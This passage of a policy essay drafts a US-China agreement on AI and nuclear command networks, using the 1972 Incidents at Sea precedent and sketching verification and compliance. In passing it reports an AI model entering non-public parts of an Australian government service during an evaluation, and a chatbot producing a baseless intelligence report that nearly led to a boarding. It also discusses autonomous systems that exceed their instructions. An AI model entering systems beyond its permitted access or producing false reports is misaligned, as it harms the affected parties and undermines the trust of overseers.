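Public statements show which reasons a government is prepared to defend. They also give outsiders something to compare with its later behaviour, as the Pentagon's directive will. But governments choose reasons to suit their audience. At the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes, Russia and China stressed the harm a test ban would do to those countries, while PLA Daily emphasised the American lead. Both arguments may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell from them which one decided the vote.

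Governments can also decline to give a reason. When Løvold asked about the proposed treaty mandate in October 2026, the State Department said it did not comment on ongoing negotiations, and the Russian mission in Geneva did not reply. Such silence is consistent with all five explanations.

Expert interviews are most useful for finding explanations that an outsider would miss, such as China's possible reluctance to support something Russia opposed. They are a poor way to rank those explanations. Experts who agree may have read the same newspapers and talked to the same officials, so five interviews may amount to only one or two independent pieces of evidence.

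A government's stated reason for refusing can be true without being why it refused. The simplest check is to find another government that had the same complaint and signed anyway, as Mexico did in 2022. A stronger check is to resolve the complaint and see whether the refusal continues. Neither check reveals the instructions a government sent its delegation, which would show whether Russia's negotiators in Geneva had orders to refuse or had received no answer.

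## Draft an offer that a rival can accept

A human-control pledge covers what a state does with its own weapons, but an AI system could also start a nuclear crisis by breaking into a rival's command networks. In September 2026 an American and a Chinese security expert proposed rules against such break-ins, and later that month their governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Combining the rules with the channel would make a complete offer that either government could put to the other.

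### What the experts proposed

Brookings, a Washington think tank, published the proposals in *Advancing human control of military AI*, by Brookings' Melanie Sisson and Fudan University's Tianjiao Jiang. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

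Jiang proposes that AI should never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. He warns that one country's automated defences might react to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake this for an attack and retaliate.

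Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas. They come from an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019, so officials on both sides have at least had a chance to hear them.

### What the governments agreed, and what happened in November

The two governments issued separate, differently worded announcements of the AI dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". The White House also said the two leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence", which the Chinese text does not use.

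China and the US held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that they planned to take up specific problems in November. The account's list of topics, published in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, includes which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't.

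Those questions were still open on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. They had not announced a date for the exchange either. A week later, Abiri's column for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), treated the channel as a good first step, and the accompanying caption still said the next round was due that month.

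By early December neither government appears to have published a date, a list of participants or a result, though officials may have met privately. The known results of November are Bessent's account of the presidents' understanding on military decisions and Trump's statement, reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. A designer should therefore assume that the channel has been decided on but has no agreed rules.

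### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Lonergan judges the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they impose no limits and nobody will verify or enforce them. Such measures should make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate.

A confidence-building measure can fail even if nobody cheats, because the officials who are asked a question may not know the answer or may not be allowed to give it. This differs from an arms control agreement, which fails if a party secretly keeps the weapons it promised to give up.

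A promise about command networks falls between a confidence-building measure and an arms control agreement. It restricts states more than a hotline does because it forbids one kind of operation, but it takes no capability away and nobody can inspect for compliance. It makes sense to present it as a confidence-building measure to China, which has suspended arms control talks over other disputes, and to an American administration that dislikes limits on AI. But Lonergan notes that Beijing also sees AI as a risk to the security of the regime and the Party. Even with that label, officials who see an incident that way may be reluctant to tell a foreign government about it.

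### Incidents at sea, 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other at close range, aimed guns at each other and occasionally collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. They promised that their ships would keep clear of each other, would not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships, and would not shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. They also promised to give several days' warning of dangerous exercises on the high seas. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side had or where they could sail.

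The agreement had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a ship's crew could see whether another ship was aiming at them. Each navy collected its own evidence and passed complaints through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Naval officers met once a year to review the incidents. The agreement renewed automatically every three years unless a party gave six months' notice.

Soviet negotiators wanted to set a minimum distance between ships, but the Americans did not. The two sides left out the number and told their ships to stay "well clear". They never agreed on a distance, but the annual meetings let them argue about particular cases.

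Both navies sometimes broke the rules, but officers on both sides reported far fewer serious incidents and considered the agreement a success. The meetings continued through the worst years of the early 1980s, though a quarrel over the killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the 1985 meeting. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed, so the rules could still fail when the two sides disagreed about where they applied. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the agreement, because relations between the two countries were also improving in 1972.

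### The parallel reductions of 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. On 5 October Gorbachev announced similar measures and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. In January 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed and extended the promises.

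The two sides signed nothing and agreed on no inspections. Satellites could show that bombers had left alert, but outsiders could not count the warheads that each side took apart. The United States had withdrawn its tactical weapons from ships by mid-1992, and by then Russia had collected the Soviet ones from the other former republics. American officials later accused Russia of keeping some ground-based weapons that it had promised to eliminate, but they had no accepted way to prove it without agreed counting rules or inspections.

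The 1972 agreement is the better model for the main offer. The 1991 method was fast, but both governments badly wanted the same thing at the time. Bush feared that Moscow would lose control of its weapons, and Gorbachev had neither the money nor the political strength to keep them all. China and the United States face no comparable emergency. The 1991 method is a fallback if they can't agree on a joint text.

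### A draft text

The following draft has six short articles.

1. Neither government will use an AI system to enter, alter or disrupt the networks through which the other detects a nuclear attack, decides on nuclear use or sends nuclear orders, unless an authorised person has ordered that operation against that network. This article does not imply that an operation ordered by a person is acceptable.
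2. A government that learns of such an entry by an AI system under its control, without such an order, will tell the other at once and provide the technical details needed to find and remove the software. It will do the same if it learns that a private company's system has entered such a network.
3. Each government will staff a military duty office at all hours. The office will acknowledge a message within 30 minutes and give a first account within six hours, even if the account is only that the government does not yet know.
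4. A government that suspects a breach will ask for an explanation through this office before making a public accusation. Refusing to disclose secret information is not in itself proof of a breach. If the matter remains open, experts will meet within 30 days.
5. Officers and technical experts will meet every year to review incidents, test results and the working of these articles.
6. The articles will apply for three years and renew themselves. Either government may leave with six months' notice. The duty offices will continue to operate if the other articles lapse.

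### Scope

Article 1 covers only attacks that no person ordered. A broader promise not to attack nuclear command networks at all would make both countries safer if they kept it. But it would remove an option that the United States may want for limiting the damage of a nuclear war, and it would favour China, which has the smaller arsenal. An American president would probably refuse it or demand a lot in return.

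The last sentence of Article 1 is there because a partial ban can look like permission for whatever it doesn't cover. New Zealand made this objection to Russia's promise not to be first to place weapons in space.

The draft requires each order to specify a particular operation and network, and leaves the individual steps to the software. The promise would mean nothing if a general could authorise software to attack "enemy networks" at any time, but no cyber unit could work under a rule that a person must approve every command.

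It also avoids the phrase "human control". Jiang is right that two governments could use it to justify very different degrees of autonomy, but a general definition could take years, and the 1972 agreement worked without setting a minimum distance. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the American and Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have written parallel glossaries so that each side can see what the other means. An annex could print the two sides' definitions of "human control" together and note where they differ.

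For a similar reason, the draft describes what the networks do instead of using the term "NC3", which has a narrower meaning in China. The parties could instead exchange lists of the protected networks, but a complete list would reveal to the other side what to attack. Without one, the parties may disagree about whether Article 1 covers some satellites and cables that carry both nuclear and conventional messages. They could begin by naming a few systems that everyone already knows about, such as the large warning radars.

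### Equal burdens

In September China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, tied the AI dialogue to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The draft gives both governments the same duties, but those duties can burden one more than the other.

Private companies are difficult to cover in the promise. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. A company's model could similarly enter a military network without any official knowing. Making governments responsible for all such accidents would probably burden the United States more, because journalists and employees there are more likely to reveal them. But leaving companies out entirely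 would ignore a real danger. So Article 1 applies only to the governments' own operations, while the duty to warn in Article 2 also covers companies.

The threshold for a warning is deliberately high. Wang (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, recounts a case from a CNN report. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter.

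Incidents like this may be more common than software loose in a missile-warning network, and Beijing would certainly want to hear of them. But a duty to report every near miss would require a government to disclose operations it had secretly called off. Each side would probably break that duty in the first year, and the other would learn of it from the press. It is better to require reports only of nuclear near misses and invite reports of the rest at the annual meeting.

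### Authorship and the matching concession

The American and Chinese proposals overlap enough to serve as a starting point, so neither government would have to accept its rival's draft. Members of the two delegations have written together before, in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. A text from Washington alone would look like an American request, and a neutral state drafting one would know less about the networks than the two militaries do.

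The September paper gives one American and one Chinese view rather than a text that both authors agreed on line by line, so officials would still have to merge the proposals. One way is to let American officers draft Article 1 and Chinese officers draft Article 3, so that each side writes the part that restrains or burdens it most.

That division also points to a fair exchange. China, with fewer weapons, probably has more to gain from Article 1. The United States, which has complained for years that nobody in Beijing answers in a crisis, would gain more from Article 3. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Each government would thus give the other something new on the same subject.

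A larger package could include chip controls, but Wang reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had kept them off the agenda in September. A promise about nuclear networks also shouldn't be tied to trade, because a tariff dispute could then end it. The two countries have extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

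Ng also reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The proposer could hand over the text there and ask for comments by the spring, since seeking a signature at the summit would leave Beijing only days to study it.

### Evidence of compliance

Neither government will let the other inspect its nuclear command networks, but Article 1 is easier to check without inspection than the Lima sentence. Checking the Lima sentence requires seeing inside the rival's command system, while a rival's breach of Article 1 would occur in a government's own networks, which it already watches for intruders. Each ship's crew in 1972 could similarly watch the other ship.

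The comparison is imperfect because a sailor could see which ship was aiming a gun, while an intruder in a network can hide its origin. Even if investigators trace the software to the other government, they can't tell whether a person ordered the operation. A victim may also prefer to say nothing, because complaining would show the intruder what the victim's defences can detect.

The annual meeting can provide some weaker evidence. Each side could describe who is authorized to order an operation against a nuclear network and how a unit records the order. These accounts may be false, but a false account is harder to keep consistent when officers must repeat it every year to the other side's experts.

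### What to do about an alleged breach

Suppose American technicians find Chinese software in a missile-warning network during a crisis over Taiwan, and officials think there is a 20% chance that Beijing ordered it there as the start of an attack. If they called the duty office, they would learn almost nothing from a simple denial, because Beijing would deny it whether or not it had given the order.

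Article 2 calls for the details needed to remove a government's software, which are more informative than a denial. A government that hands them over loses access to the network and usually a hacking tool as well. That loss matters much more to an attacker than to a government that never wanted the software there. Suppose a government would provide working details within six hours 80% of the time after an accident, but only 10% of the time after a deliberate attack. If the chance of a deliberate attack is initially 20%, it falls to 3% when working details arrive within six hours and rises to 53% when they don't.

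These figures are invented, and an attacker with several tools could give one up to protect the rest. The figures also illustrate the danger of a slow bureaucracy. Freeman writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. If an innocent government also had only a 10% chance of answering in time, silence would leave the officials' estimate at 20%, where it started, provided they knew about the delays. Officials who expected a quick answer would read the silence as a sign of guilt.

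The leaders of both countries should therefore approve a few standard replies in advance, based on the categories in Jiang's proposal: the operation was accidental, it was unauthorised, or the government is still investigating. A duty officer could send the last reply without asking anyone.

This is also why the draft assigns the channel to the militaries. In the United States, Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the AI talks, and Wang reports that China had not clearly named anyone to answer the hotline. Trade officials can discuss the risks of AI, but they can't find out in the middle of the night whose software is in a warning network. In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News. The duty offices could be part of that arrangement, whereas a separate AI hotline would be another line that might go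 unanswered.

The draft has no penalty for a breach. The injured side could suspend Article 1, complain in public or retaliate, as it could without an agreement. An automatic penalty would look stronger, but the parties could apply it only after agreeing on who had caused an intrusion, and in a serious case they wouldn't agree.

### Review and exit

Annual meetings let the parties adjust the articles as the software changes. AI changes too quickly to wait until the end of the term, but senior officials would soon delegate monthly meetings to junior ones. The three-year term comes from the 1972 agreement. If the presidents signed in the middle of 2027, the agreement would run until the middle of 2030, so the next American president would take office with it in force and have more than a year to decide whether to keep it.

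Six months' notice is a compromise between immediate exit, which would alarm the other side in a crisis, and a permanent promise, which would make lawyers and generals on both sides more careful about signing. The duty offices stay open after either government leaves because that is when both will need them most.

The draft does not include Russia. On 19 November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States declared, without setting a timetable, that they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, which may eventually offer a way to include Moscow. Starting with all three would bring in Russia's wider agenda and China's objection to three-way nuclear talks. If Beijing rejects any joint text, Washington can announce Article 1 as its own policy and invite China to do the same, as Bush did in 1991. This approach would leave out the duty offices, which no government can create alone.

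### Would such an agreement change anything?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom published the main objection to designs like this in 1996, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* Other scholars had observed that states keep most of their agreements even though punishment is rare, and had concluded that enforcement matters little and that most breaches come from unclear texts or a lack of capacity. Downs and his colleagues replied that states mostly choose to sign agreements that require little of them, so a good record of compliance may only show that the agreements were easy to keep.

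An agreement is deeper the further it makes a state depart from what it would have done without one. States usually have more to gain by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs a heavier punishment. Suppose a government caught breaching the draft would lose the channel, which it values at 4, and the other side would detect half of all breaches. The expected loss from a breach is 2. That is enough to deter a breach that would gain the government 1, but not one that would gain it 10, such as breaking a total ban on attacking command networks.

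By this standard Article 1 is shallow. Neither government is known to want software that attacks nuclear command networks on its own initiative, and most generals would probably forbid it anyway, so years without a breach would be weak evidence that the promise had worked. If a government would let such an attack happen in 2% of crises without the agreement and 1% with it, the chance of getting through 20 crises without an attack is 67% without the agreement and 82% with it. An official who initially thought it equally likely that the agreement halved the risk or had no effect should be only 55% confident that it halved the risk after 20 crises without an attack.

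Articles 2 and 3 are deeper because they require things that neither government does today. China would have to let an officer answer a call before the leadership had decided what to say. Each side would have to report an embarrassing failure to its main rival and give up a tool. Downs and his colleagues would expect trouble and ask how a government that stays silent would be punished. The only punishment in the draft is the suspicion that silence causes, which may not be enough.

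The usual reply is that shallow measures build channels and knowledge that deeper agreements can use later. Officers get to know their counterparts, and each side learns what the other counts as an incident. The naval agreement partly supports this reply, because officers who had begun by discussing searchlights were still meeting during the worst quarrels of the 1980s. But it never led to a deeper agreement limiting the two navies.

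The reply is easy to make and seldom tested, but this design would allow a test. Suppose each side made one unannounced call a month, and the other answered within 30 minutes all 12 times in the first year. That would be strong evidence of a change, since an office that answered only half of such calls would have a 0.02% chance of answering all 12. But it would show only that each side answers on ordinary days. Better evidence would be an answer in the middle of a dispute, a warning about an incident that the other side had not discovered, or a change in one government's procedures after an annual meeting. If none of these had appeared after three years, the sceptics would have the better case.

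### Signs of failure

Some warning signs can have harmless causes, so each needs a second look before anyone gives up on the agreement.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments describe the agreement differently | Each is addressing its own public | Whether they publish one joint text |
| Nobody uses the channel | There were no serious incidents | Whether the press reports one that should have led to a warning |
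| Test calls go unanswered | Technical faults or new staff | Whether answers improve after a complaint |
| Definitions remain in dispute | The parties can handle cases without them | Whether a dispute about words stops them from discussing an actual case |
| One side cancels an annual meeting | A short protest about something else | Whether it accepts a new date within months |
| Each side reports only the other's failures | Its own systems had none | Whether later leaks show that it had some |

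By the end of September, the US and Chinese governments were already using different names for the same dialogue. EconoTimes found a difference in substance too. Bessent expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions, but China's public summary listed neither. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the two sides might begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder even that.

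The lack of news about the November exchange is a further, weak sign, because governments often meet quietly before they have anything to announce. A joint statement that named the two duty offices and gave their first test date would be worth more than another declaration that AI must remain under human control.
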